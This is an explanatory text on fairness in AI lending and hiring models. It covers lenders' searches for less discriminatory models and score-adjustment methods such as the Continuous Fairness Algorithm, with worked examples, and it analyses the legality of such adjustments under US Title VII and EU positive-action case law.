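The best-documented dispute over an alternative concerned Upstart, an American company whose AI model helps banks decide on personal loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, reported that graduates of a historically Black university might pay more for an Upstart loan than similar graduates of another university. Upstart then agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax independently monitor its lending. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

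The monitor found a significant gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. It also identified models that would have narrowed the gap, with some loss of accuracy. Upstart and the monitor could not agree whether a less accurate model was a viable alternative, and the monitorship ended without an answer. They lacked a legal rule on how much accuracy a lender must give up. Better measurement would not have settled the matter, because they already had the model, the data and expert statisticians.

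Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes the company's own approach. In adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts an applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and training penalizes the first model whenever the second is correct. The first model gradually learns to predict repayment in ways that reveal less about group membership. The technique uses group data in training, which raises the separate question of whether this is lawful.

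The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, a student lender, involved a simpler alternative. In July 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 million and set up testing and internal controls for its AI models, after the state's attorney general alleged that it had failed to test them for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which, according to the attorney general, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A borrower with a good income and a clean record could lose points because other people from her college had not repaid their loans. Other lenders can see from the settlement what a state may pursue while the federal agencies hold back, although it is not a court ruling.

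### What lenders do when nobody is watching the search

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides the first systematic account of how lenders search for alternatives. The team, which included researchers at the non-profit Upturn, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every participant at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending, which is more than researchers have found in most industries, but the lenders' searches varied enormously.

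Most participants relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model and measures the disparity again. This can catch an input like Earnest's college default rate. It works badly for a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, because the others make up for the missing one. One engineer called it an old-school method that no longer works. A few lenders instead trained thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best.

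Some lenders accepted no loss of performance. One participant had heard modellers call a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure meaningful. Another pointed out that firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. It is hard to see why a lender that accepts such a loss by delaying retraining should reject the same loss when it would reduce a racial disparity. A court could reasonably hold the lender to the same tolerance in both cases.

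The business side usually made the decision. The fair lending team could recommend an alternative, but an executive could reject it as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Many lenders also kept group data away from the people who built the models, for fear of disparate treatment claims. The builders might learn only that their model had failed, without seeing the results they needed to fix it. One bank gave its developers an automatic bias check but limited how many times they could run it, so that they couldn't infer the group data from the results.

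Participants said they did this work mainly because federal examiners visited and asked about it, and much less because they feared lawsuits. The findings are partly out of date because the interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from its credit rule. The sample also included no smaller lenders or state regulators. If participants were right about their motives, many searches will shrink now that the examiners have stopped asking, although borrowers can still sue and states can still investigate.

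Supervised lenders prepared memos for regulators listing the model's inputs, its performance, the alternatives found and the reasons for rejecting them. One engineer saw a large gap between lenders that wanted to demonstrate effort and those that wanted to find a better model. Because both can produce similar memos, anyone assessing one should ask for the results of every candidate model, including the rejected ones, and for proof that the lender set its tolerance before seeing those results.

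## Adjusting raw scores with a fairness model

If the retail chain can't find a better model, it can keep the one it has and adjust its scores. Zehlike and colleagues designed a method for this, the Continuous Fairness Algorithm, with legal thresholds in mind. It moves each group's scores towards a common distribution, and the user decides how far. For instance, a user who wants to satisfy the four-fifths rule can move the scores just far enough to bring the impact ratio to 0.8.

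### How the Continuous Fairness Algorithm works

The algorithm starts from the distribution of raw scores in each group, meaning the share of its members who get each score. To turn one distribution into another, it needs a transport map, a rule T that gives everyone in the group with raw score x a new score T(x). Many maps lead to the same new distribution, including one that reverses the group's ranking. The optimal transport map changes the scores least, measured by the average of (x − T(x))² over the group. Because of the square, one ten-point change counts as much as a hundred one-point changes.

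The common target is the barycentre, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. It minimises the total squared distance to those distributions, with each group weighted by its share of the applicants. Dwork and colleagues had suggested moving the disadvantaged group onto the favoured group's distribution instead.

When the score is a single number, the barycentre needs no advanced mathematics. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, give the formula:

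T(x) = Σ wⱼ Qⱼ(F(x))

F(x) is the applicant's percentile within her own group, Qⱼ gives the score at that percentile in group j, and wⱼ is group j's share of all applicants. The adjusted score is the average of the groups' scores at that percentile, weighted by group size.

The parameter theta (θ) then sets how far everyone moves:

T_θ(x) = (1 − θ)x + θT(x)

At θ = 0 the scores stay as they are, which suits the worldview "what you see is what you get". At θ = 1 every group's score distribution is moved to the barycentre, which suits the worldview "we're all equal".

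### The retail chain's scores

Suppose the chain's raw scores follow a bell curve in each group, with a mean of 60 in group A, a mean of 56.8 in group B and a standard deviation of 10 in both. A cut-off of about 65.2 then selects 26% of all applicants, 180 from group A and 80 from group B, as before.

The barycentre is a bell curve with the same spread and a mean of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 56.8 = 58.72. Full adjustment therefore subtracts 1.28 points from every score in group A and adds 1.92 points to every score in group B. Partial adjustment shifts each score by a fraction θ of these amounts. The number of interviews stays at 260 throughout the table.

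| θ | Raw score needed in A | Raw score needed in B | Selected from A and B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 180 and 80 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 174 and 86 | 0.74 |
| 0.45 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 169 and 91 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 162 and 98 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 156 and 104 | 1.00 |

A θ of about 0.45 is enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. (The curves give a ratio of 0.80, or 0.81 after rounding to whole people.) An applicant from group B with a raw score of 64.5 has an adjusted score of 65.4 and gets an interview. An applicant from group A with a raw score of 65.5 drops to 64.9 and doesn't get one. More generally, anyone in group B overtakes anyone in group A who was ahead by less than 3.2θ points, or 1.44 points here.

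The chain itself loses very little from the eleven swaps. If a given raw score predicts the same performance in both groups, and the correlation is 0.30 as assumed earlier, the swaps reduce the expected number of successful hires by about 0.1, because everyone who changes places was close to the cut-off. The retrained model with an impact ratio of 0.86 reduced that number by two.

The impact ratio depends on the selection rate and the gap between the groups as well as on θ. If the chain kept θ at 0.45 but interviewed only the top 5% of applicants, the ratio would be 0.69. At the usual selection rate, it would be 0.70 if next year's groups were 5 points apart instead of 3.2, and 0.90 if they were 1.6 points apart. Zehlike and colleagues count this as a strength, since the algorithm sets no quota and group B's selection rate rises in a year when its applicants score well. But a court can learn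 almost nothing from a statement such as "this system uses θ = 0.45" without the cut-off and the ratio measured on actual applicants. Full adjustment avoids the problem in theory, because identical distributions give equal selection rates at every cut-off. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) uses a similar interpolation and tunes it for parity across cut-offs.

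### What the proof covers

The main theorem covers the case θ = 1, where every group gets the same score distribution. Of all the ways to do this, the algorithm's choice of target and maps changes the scores least, measured by squared difference, and least distorts the differences between members of the same group. If the score is a single number, the ranking within each group stays the same.

Zehlike and colleagues describe the first of these properties as maximising the decision maker's utility, which slightly overstates it. The chain wants good employees, and keeping changes to scores small serves that goal only if the raw scores were a good guide to begin with. If supervisors' biased ratings shaped the model, staying close to its output preserves some of their bias.

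The algorithm does not preserve the ranking of people across groups, and the ranking changes greatly when the groups' scores are far apart. Zehlike and colleagues imagine a college that admits half its applicants, where one group's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and the other's from 0.5 to 1. Full adjustment moves both groups to the range from 0.25 to 0.75, and the college admits the higher-scoring half of each. An applicant with a raw score of 0.3 gets in and one with 0.7 does not. The theorem does not establish whether this corrects a bias or is unjust to the second applicant.

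The formula also treats every group alike. If a group that usually faces discrimination scores better than the barycentre, a high θ pulls its scores down. Zehlike and colleagues therefore advise users to look at each group's raw performance first. Users can also give each group its own θ. A bank might choose a higher θ for Black men than for Black women or white men if it had evidence that its scores were more biased against Black men.

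The theorem does not cover values of θ between 0 and 1, which a user with a legal threshold in mind would choose. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) largely fill this gap in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*. They measure unfairness as the groups' weighted squared distance from their barycentre, and prove that no other adjustment achieves the same reduction in unfairness with a smaller squared error. The error is proportional to θ², and the remaining unfairness is proportional to (1 − θ)². At θ = 0.29, the adjustment removes about half the unfairness, with about 8.5% of the error that removing all of it would introduce.

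That is a strong argument for partial adjustment, but the law does not use this measure of unfairness. Halving unfairness by this measure would bring the retail chain's impact ratio only to 0.75. The result also assumes that the raw score is the best possible prediction of the outcome, which few employers could show.

### Early experiments

Zehlike and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100,000 artificial scores, divided by gender and ethnicity into six groups of equal size. Three of the groups had lower scores than the others. They measured how much the adjustment disturbed the ranking with a standard search-engine metric that gives most weight to the top places. Ranking quality fell by at most 3.9% at θ = 0.5 and 10.1% at θ = 1. These figures are upper estimates of the harm because the researchers treated the raw ranking as perfect, and where it was biased, some of the measured loss would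 be an improvement.

They then asked how far down the ranking an organisation would have to go before each disadvantaged group's share of the selected people reached 80% of its share of the population:

| Group | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least disadvantaged of the three | 53,000 | 46,000 | 5,000 |
| Middle | 64,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| Most disadvantaged | 95,000 | 93,000 | 91,000 |

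Full adjustment failed in the last row. In theory it gives every group its proportionate share at any rank, but the group that needed the most help got almost none. That group had over 16,000 members, so small size can't be the reason. Zehlike and colleagues also report problems with groups whose scores vary too little, and with turning smooth curves into a computer program that sorts scores into bins. Even at θ = 0, where nothing should change, about a quarter of the top 2,000 places went to different people, so Zehlike and colleagues recommend using the raw scores in that case. They also warn against using the algorithm where an organisation accepts only the first 10 to 100 people.

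The second experiment used admission test scores of 21,792 American law students, less than 6% of whom were Black. In the top 500 by raw score, Black students had less than a fifth of their proportionate share. At θ = 1 they had about their full share, and ranking quality fell by no more than 1.2%. But the result depended on the size of the class. Black students' share was above the 80% line for classes of 400 to 600, below it again for somewhat larger classes, and above it for classes of 1,200 to 6,500. A law school that tested the algorithm for a class of 500 could not assume it would work for one of 800.

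Both experiments compare a group's selection rate with that of the whole population, which is more lenient than the four-fifths rule's comparison with the most selected group. The retail chain would pass the lenient test by interviewing 84 people from group B and 176 from group A, an impact ratio of 0.72. Zehlike and colleagues also refer to a European threshold of 75%, which legal scholars have assumed but the Court of Justice has never adopted. These early results from two data sets support the idea more strongly than they support the software.

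### Separate cut-offs and repaired data

For a single yes-or-no decision, the chain could skip the transport maps, set two cut-offs, 65.8 for group A and 64.3 for group B, and interview the same people. The algorithm's extra complexity is worthwhile when a score has several uses, as when a bank uses it both to approve loans and to set interest rates.

Separate cut-offs are much better tested. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied the cut-off tool from Fairlearn, a free software toolkit, to models for lending, law school, health care and other fields. The tool narrowed the gap between groups' selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5.

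The five failures among the large gaps had ordinary causes. The measure compared the most and least favoured groups regardless of size, so a few people could decide the result. One test set, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 cases improved. The remaining failure disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs on data not used to train the model. The finding about small gaps is weaker because it rests on four cases, two of which compared types of business rather than people.

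One of Narla's results shows why an auditor should ask for the selection rates as well as their ratio. A model trained on data from the lender Lending Club marked the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. After the adjustment the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the share of borrowers marked as likely defaulters rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of the rise came from a change in what the software was optimising. Even so, a bank that adopted these cut-offs would have equalised the rates by turning away many borrowers who would have repaid.

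The tool also decides some cases by a random draw, so it gave different results on identical runs until Narla fixed its random seed. An employer would struggle to explain to a court why a rejected applicant might have got an interview on another run. The Continuous Fairness Algorithm largely avoids random draws when few people share exactly the same score.

Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, had earlier proposed repairing the data instead of the final score. Their method also moves the groups towards a common distribution and allows a partial repair. The main mathematical difference is that the common distribution is a median rather than an average. Suppose three equally large groups have scores of 60, 62 and 73 at the same percentile. The median moves all three to 62, while the average, or barycentre, moves them to 65. The median minimises the total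 number of points moved, but it moves the third group 11 points, whereas the barycentre moves no group more than 8. Zehlike and colleagues prefer the average because they expect a score to lose usefulness at an increasing rate as it moves away from the truth. That is plausible for a loan decision, but it is an assumption about the user, and neither method is right for everyone. Feldman and colleagues also proposed a separate test for certifying data as free of disparate impact.

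### When calibration and equal errors conflict

All of these adjustments aim at statistical parity. An organisation that trusts its recorded outcomes may prefer calibration or equal error rates, but it usually can't achieve both when the groups' success rates differ.

Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, give a short proof of this theorem, which Kleinberg and colleagues first established. Let each score be an estimated probability of success, and let b be the share of a group that would in fact succeed. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal b. The two balance criteria require that people who would fail have the same average score x in every group, and that people who would succeed have the same average score y in every group. Together they give

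x(1 − b) + yb = b, and therefore x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

The left side of the equation is the same for all groups, but the right side depends on each group's success rate. The equation can therefore hold for every group only if the groups have the same success rate or prediction is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1.

The retail chain has success rates of 55% in group A and 42.5% in group B. If its scores are calibrated and people who would fail average 0.40 in both groups, then people who would succeed must average 0.67 in group A but only 0.46 in group B. The chain can raise the 0.46 average only by making group B's scores too high on average or by giving people in group B who would fail lower scores than their counterparts in group A.

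The method in *Beyond Incompatibility* lets the user choose a compromise between the three criteria, within the limits set by the theorem. It first computes three versions of each group's scores, one for each criterion, then uses optimal transport to find their weighted barycentre, with weights that add up to 1. Giving one criterion a weight of 1 satisfies it fully but may worsen the results on the other two.

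In a test on artificial credit data, the original model refused 99% of the creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group and 0.2% of those in the favoured group. Equal weights changed these figures to 45% and 3.2%, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.3% because the original scores were badly calibrated. The disadvantaged group's chance of a loan was still less than a tenth of the other group's, because the data contained a large difference in true creditworthiness and criteria based on outcomes allow such differences to affect lending decisions. The bank's errors would be distributed more fairly, but it would still need to justify its impact ratio.

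The method did little for COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Only defendants near the cut-off changed category, and the tool's accuracy there was so low that *Beyond Incompatibility* recommends abandoning the model, because it is "futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing."

For small or well-secured loans, *Beyond Incompatibility* suggests a weight of 0.5 on calibration, 0.35 on equal scores among people who would repay, and 0.15 on equal scores among people who would default. The second weight is higher than the third because refusing a good borrower does more harm in these cases than lending to a bad one. A default on a large loan with little collateral can ruin the borrower, so the third weight should be higher for such loans. The paper argues that the law can't demand the impossible, so courts must accept a reasonable trade-off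 between the three criteria as part of the justification.

That argument is a good answer to a claimant who insists on all three criteria at once, but it does not justify choosing a weight of 0.35 rather than 0.25. A bank that adopted these figures would have to persuade the court that they suit its own loans.

The method also needs reliable outcomes, which an organisation rarely has for the people it rejected. *Beyond Incompatibility* itself recommends statistical parity where outcomes can't be compared between groups. Ratings from the supervisors who mark everyone in group B down would not be comparable, and calibrating scores to them would build the supervisors' bias into the scores.

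### Adjusting scores without knowing anyone's group

The adjustments so far require the chain to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Often it won't know, or the law won't let it use the information. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows that guessing the group from the other data and then applying the usual formula generally fails to produce parity. In the paper's example with artificial data, the original gap between the groups remained.

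Divol and Gaucher had worked out what the best adjustment looks like for two groups. It depends on two numbers, the predicted outcome and a measure of how strongly the person's data point to one group:

Δ = P(B | data) / P(B) − P(A | data) / P(A)

Group B makes up 40% of applicants to the retail chain. If an applicant's data suggest a 40% chance that she belongs to group B, Δ is therefore 0 and her score stays the same. If they suggest a 70% chance, Δ is 0.7/0.4 − 0.3/0.6 = 1.25 and her score is adjusted.

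The organisation never records anyone's group when making the decision, but the group still affects the result. Divol and Gaucher describe this as "indirectly implementing disparate treatment". The adjustment can also change the ranking within a group, which the group-aware version never does. If two applicants from group B have the same predicted performance but only one lives in a neighbourhood where most people belong to group B, her score may rise more. An applicant from group A who lives in the same neighbourhood benefits as well, even though the postcode doesn't predict how well any of them would do the job.

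Generali Lince and colleagues extend this to partial adjustment with an algorithm called FAUST. It pairs people whose data suggest they belong to different groups and moves their scores towards each other. The stronger the evidence about someone's group, the further their score moves. In tests on the grades of 20,649 law students and on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, FAUST matched or beat the existing methods that don't use group data when making a decision. The developer still needs group data to build the adjustment, and FAUST so far handles only two groups.

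They also compare two ways of measuring the remaining unfairness, and the choice determines whose scores change and by how much. If the measure is squared distance, everyone's score moves part of the way towards equality, as in the Continuous Fairness Algorithm. If it is the share of people whose scores have no counterpart in the other group, some scores move all the way and others don't move at all. The scores left unchanged are those that would have to move furthest, typically at the extremes. An employer that interviews only the highest scorers could then report a large reduction in unfairness while interviewing almost the same people.

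*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) presents a different method for models that use the protected characteristic as an input. The method averages the model's predictions over the alternative values of that characteristic, which removes the characteristic's direct influence without retraining the model. It would not help the women who lost points for career gaps, because that company's software never used sex as an input.

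### Who should set theta

In the retail chain's example, adjustment leaves a gap of 3.2(1 − θ) points, so θ can be read as the share of the original gap that the chain attributes to biased data or bad measurement. Choosing 0.45 because it produces an impact ratio of 0.8 would be a mistake, because the choice would be based on a rule of thumb for investigators rather than on how biased the scores are.

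A validation study would be a better starting point. If it showed that people from group B perform as well as people from group A who score 1.6 points higher, half the gap would not reflect a difference in performance, and θ should be 0.5. In the earlier example that difference was 10 points, and even θ = 1 would correct less than a third of it, because the algorithm stops at parity. An employer in that position needs a new model. If the performance ratings are themselves biased, the study alone can't determine θ, and someone has to judge how much to trust the ratings.

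Zehlike and colleagues propose that an impartial body, rather than the company, make that judgment, transform the scores and give only the adjusted ones to the bank or employer. Ideally, the legislature would guide this body after a public debate. The body could be a government agency or a private firm similar to a financial auditor, and they acknowledge that either could have conflicts of interest. A company that sets θ itself has a reason to pick the lowest value that keeps it out of court, but an auditor that the company pays may not be much stricter.

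They also suggest that θ should be higher where the raw scores are less trustworthy, and where decisions shape people's future or concern basic needs, such as university admissions, large loans, housing and health insurance. It could be lower where a decision mainly rewards past performance, and they include job applications in this category. The first principle is sound, but it is hard to accept that job applications belong in the second group. A first job shapes a person's prospects at least as much as a large loan does, and EU law protects more characteristics in employment than in any other field.

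Even a law that looks strict may settle little, as insurance shows. The Test-Achats ruling barred insurers from charging men and women different prices, and Zehlike and colleagues suggest that European insurers respond by using θ = 1 to remove sex differences from their risk scores. However, the European Commission's guidelines still allow risk factors that are correlated with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. Full parity is therefore the cautious choice for an insurer, but it goes further than the ruling requires.

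Whoever sets θ should do so before seeing which applicants gain or lose, and should write down the reasons, because a court will ask for them. An American employer should first ask whether it may use any value above zero, because Title VII forbids adjusting the scores of employment-related tests by race or sex.

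## When adjusting scores is lawful

At θ = 0.45, the retail chain interviews an applicant from group B with a raw score of 64.5 and turns away an applicant from group A with 65.5. The second applicant's complaint is that he had the higher score and lost the interview because of his ethnicity. In the European Union, whether the adjustment is lawful depends mostly on how close the two candidates are and whether anyone considered them individually. In the United States, it depends mostly on timing, because an employer has a good deal of freedom while it designs a test or trains a model but very little once applicants have scores.

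### The American ban on score adjustment

The main legal restriction on adjusting scores is section 703(l) of Title VII (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995). An employer may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cut-offs for them or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers hiring, promotion and the referral of candidates to employers.

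Congress passed it in 1991 to end within-group norming, which the US Employment Service began promoting in 1981 for its General Aptitude Test Battery. Public job centres used this test when they referred people to employers, and reported each applicant's percentile within their own racial or ethnic group. Agencies in 38 states did this. On the retail chain's figures, a score of 64.5 is at the 78th percentile of group B and 65.5 is at the 71st percentile of group A, so an employer would have seen the lower-scoring applicant as the stronger one.

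The Continuous Fairness Algorithm at θ = 1 ranks people in the same order as within-group norming, because both scores depend only on a person's percentile within her own group. This means Congress had already banned the full adjustment for employment tests 26 years before Zehlike and colleagues proposed it.

In 1989 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences supported within-group norming because the test predicted performance only modestly and its mistakes fell more heavily on minority workers who could do the job. Congress later banned the practice.

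The ban has no exception for adjustments that make a score more accurate. Posner (2001), in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, gave two examples of what it forbids. In one, an employer raises the average Black score from 100 to 110 to match the white average. In the other, an employer adds ten points to every Black applicant's score because it believes that Black workers do the job as well as white workers who score ten points higher. Even if a good validation study proved that belief correct, the employer could not add the ten points, though it could replace the test or retrain the model. This result is odd, because the uncorrected score is less accurate, but the text is hard to read any other way.

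The ban applies to adjustments of any size, so θ = 0.45 is as unlawful as θ = 1. Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment would still apply even if the chain successfully argued that software that reads CVs is not a "test", a word the statute leaves undefined. Section 703(m) also makes a practice unlawful if race was a motivating factor, even alongside other factors.

Physical fitness is an exception in practice. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who managed 29 sued. In Bauer v. Lynch (2016), the federal appeals court in Richmond held that an employer may set different standards for men and women if the standards reflect physiological differences and are equally hard for each sex to meet. That reasoning seems hard to extend to a score based on CVs or sales aptitude.

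Section 703(l) does not mention age or disability. In General Dynamics v. Cline (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age statute does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. An employer could therefore raise older applicants' scores without breaking federal law, although some state laws protect younger workers too.

### Designing the test

Before anyone takes a test, an employer may consider how different groups will do on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly left employers free to consider how to design a test so that everyone has a fair opportunity, regardless of race.

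In Hayden v. County of Nassau (1999), the federal appeals court in New York dismissed a challenge to a police entrance exam designed with race in mind. Nassau County had agreed with the Justice Department to develop an exam with less adverse impact. Its 1994 exam had 25 sections, but the county counted only nine. Sixty-eight white, Latino and female applicants sued. Judge Keith accepted that the designers had race in mind, but everyone took the same exam and the county scored all the papers the same way, without race norming or separate cut-offs, as Public Personnel Law's *Reverse discrimination* (2010) notes.

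Before the court ruled, the psychologist Gottfredson (1996) argued in *Racially Gerrymandering the Content of Police Tests* that the exam's designers had removed crucial cognitive demands to change the racial make-up of the top scorers, which left the test nearly worthless for its real purpose. If she was right, the county had a bad exam, but whether it treated applicants differently by race is a separate question. A redesign can satisfy section 703(l) and still leave the employer unable to prove that its test is job-related.

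In Hayden, the county chose the nine sections after the applicants had taken the exam. That part of the case is a poor guide for employers today, because the Supreme Court warned ten years later in Ricci that changing the weight of an exam's parts once the results are known may violate section 703(l).

The retail chain could safely drop an input such as career gaps, or add a skills test, before it opens the next round of applications. In Europe, such a redesign may be compulsory. After the Kalliri judgment on the height of police recruits, for example, a Greek police force that wants strong officers has to test applicants' strength rather than select them by height.

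### Training the model

Now suppose the chain trains a new model with a penalty for any disparity between groups A and B. The developers use group data during training, but the finished model never receives an applicant's group, and two applicants with identical data get identical scores.

The wording of section 703(l) suggests that an employer may lawfully consider group differences while training a model. An employer can only "adjust" or "alter" scores that already exist, and a model in training has not yet scored any applicants. The rest of Title VII supports this reading, because an employer cannot recognise a less discriminatory alternative without comparing how different models treat each group. It would be strange if making that comparison violated the statute.

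A penalty for disparity changes who gets an interview, and race is the reason for the change. A rejected applicant from group A could argue that race was a motivating factor under section 703(m).

Legal scholars disagree about whether race-aware design is affirmative action. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), treats it as a form of affirmative action and concludes that it can be lawful under both the statutes and the Constitution. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), objects to the label. She argues that many race-aware steps remove an unfairness that the developer would otherwise have built into the model, so they give nobody a preference and need no special justification.

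The label matters because an employer using affirmative action must point to a marked imbalance in its workforce, and its plan must be temporary and must not unnecessarily harm other workers. If Kim is right, a developer doesn't have to meet these conditions. Her account works well for a developer who discards performance ratings from prejudiced supervisors, but less well for one who keeps raising the penalty until the impact ratio reaches 0.8, because that developer is aiming at a racial result.

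In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues examined the public claims of 18 vendors. Some vendors used group data to find and remove inputs that caused a disparity, then applied the same model to every applicant. The study describes this technique as in tension with anti-discrimination law, even though it avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment. No court ruling seems to settle whether it is lawful.

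The legal line between training and adjustment is also less clear mathematically than it seems. Divol and Gaucher's method changes a person's score according to how strongly her other data suggest that she belongs to group B. If the chain applies it to existing raw scores, it is adjusting them on the basis of inferred race. But a developer could train a model that produces the same final scores in a single step, with no raw scores to adjust. A court might well ask why a postcode raises an applicant's score. If the only answer is that the postcode predicts race, the chain would have a legal problem with either version.

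An ordinary search for a less discriminatory model carries much less risk. If the chain picks candidate 2 from its earlier search before applications open, the two applicants get that model's scores, and neither can claim a right to the score the old model would have produced. The chain should keep records that prove when it chose the model and that the finished version never used group data.

European law has no counterpart to section 703(l). Weerts and colleagues point out that direct discrimination in the EU does not require intent. The decision must still rest on the protected characteristic or on something inseparable from it, as pregnancy is from sex. An applicant would struggle to prove this if everyone with the same data gets the same score. The restrictions on collecting ethnic data are a bigger obstacle for most European developers.

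### Converting scores before ranking: American law

Once a model has produced raw scores, an American employer may not adjust them by race, even if nobody has seen a ranking yet. The chain therefore can't use the algorithm to rank the applicant who scored 64.5 above the one who scored 65.5.

An employer may use score bands, which treat all scores within a range as equal. Chicago's fire department did this with its promotion exams, so a Black candidate with 92 and a white candidate with 93 could count as tied. Posner held that banding is not race norming in itself. A school does the same thing when it replaces marks with letter grades, which helps a pupil with 90 but hurts one with 89. Bands are unlawful, however, if an employer adopts them to make lower Black scores look higher.

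A neutral reason for bands is measurement error. Suppose the chain's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.90, meaning that two equivalent assessments of the same people would correlate at 0.90. The standard error of the difference between two people's scores is then

10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.90)) ≈ 4.5

and a gap has to reach about 8.8 points before it is significant at the 5% level. The one point between the two applicants tells the chain almost nothing about which of them is better.

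Banding alone hardly reduces the disparity. If the chain interviews everyone who scores above 69 and fills the remaining places by lottery among those who score from 60.2 to 69, it selects about 178 people from group A and 82 from group B. The impact ratio rises only from 0.67 to 0.69. If the chain instead took everyone from group B in the band first, it would interview about 113 people from group A and 147 from group B, which reverses the disparity. Nearly all the effect comes from how the employer breaks the ties. Breaking them by race is a preference that the employer would have to defend as affirmative action.

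The best precedent for such a defence is Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987). Santa Clara County in California promoted Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs, and its plan treated sex as one factor among several. The Supreme Court upheld the promotion. The agency had chosen Joyce from a list of seven people it considered qualified, without changing her score or Johnson's.

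Wisconsin tried something similar after 1991 with "expanded certification", which added people from underrepresented groups to the list of candidates for a job. The Wisconsin Attorney General's *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992) concluded that section 703(l) did not forbid this. That conclusion is doubtful because, although the scores stay the same, a candidate from one group can reach the list with a score that would keep others off it, which looks much like a different cut-off for that group.

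Employers have also lost their official guidance on affirmative action. Since 1979, EEOC guidelines had told employers to analyse their workforce and take reasonable voluntary steps if they found a problem, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *EEOC Rescinds Long-standing Affirmative Action Guidance* (2026). An employer that followed them in good faith with a written, dated plan could use this as a defence if sued. The EEOC (2026) voted on 29 June to withdraw the guidelines, saying they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions. The withdrawal took effect on 6 July and does not affect earlier actions (DirectEmployers, 2026).

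The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, said the change would confuse employers and deter lawful steps towards fairness, as ESG Dive (2026) reported. The change may well deter some of those steps, but it has little effect on score adjustment, because agency guidelines from 1979 could never have overridden a ban that Congress passed in 1991. The EEOC also found no court decision in which the guidelines had protected an employer.

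The commission took no position on whether Johnson or United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979) is still good law. Weber allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. Both precedents stand, but the Supreme Court has become much less willing to accept decisions based on race. An employer that relies on Johnson today should be prepared to defend it up to the Supreme Court.

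### Converting scores before ranking: European and British law

The Court of Justice of the European Union worked out its limits on positive action in four cases about women in public employment.

In Kalanke (1995), an equally qualified man and woman applied for a management job in Bremen's parks department. The city's law automatically gave priority to the woman because women held fewer than half the posts at that level. The Court found this unlawful because an absolute and unconditional priority goes beyond promoting equal opportunities.

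Marschall (1997) concerned a male teacher in North Rhine-Westphalia, which also preferred equally qualified women unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court accepted the rule because of this exception. It observed that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes, so equal qualifications do not guarantee equal chances. But the employer must assess every candidate objectively, on all the criteria that apply to them, and choose the man when those criteria favour him.

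In Badeck (2000), the Court approved most of a law from the German state of Hesse. The law reserved at least half of certain training places for women and guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented. The Court was more lenient here because a training place or an interview gives someone an opportunity but doesn't decide who gets the job. It also accepted rules under which career breaks and part-time work for family reasons must not count against a candidate. An employer that stops deducting points for career gaps can therefore cite this judgment in support.

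Abrahamsson (2000) set the outer limit on hiring preferences. A Swedish regulation required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified competitor, unless the difference in qualifications was so great that the appointment would breach the requirement of objectivity. Göteborg University used the regulation to give a professorship to a woman whom the selection board had ranked below a man. The Court held that the regulation was disproportionate and allowed a preference only between candidates of equal or substantially equal merit, after an objective assessment of each.

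Under these cases, an employer may favour someone from an underrepresented group over a candidate of roughly equal merit, as long as it considers both individually and the other candidate could still be chosen. The cases concern sex discrimination, but the race directive also permits positive action, and the Court would probably reason similarly. The employer also needs a basis in national law, such as Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, which allows private employers to take such measures.

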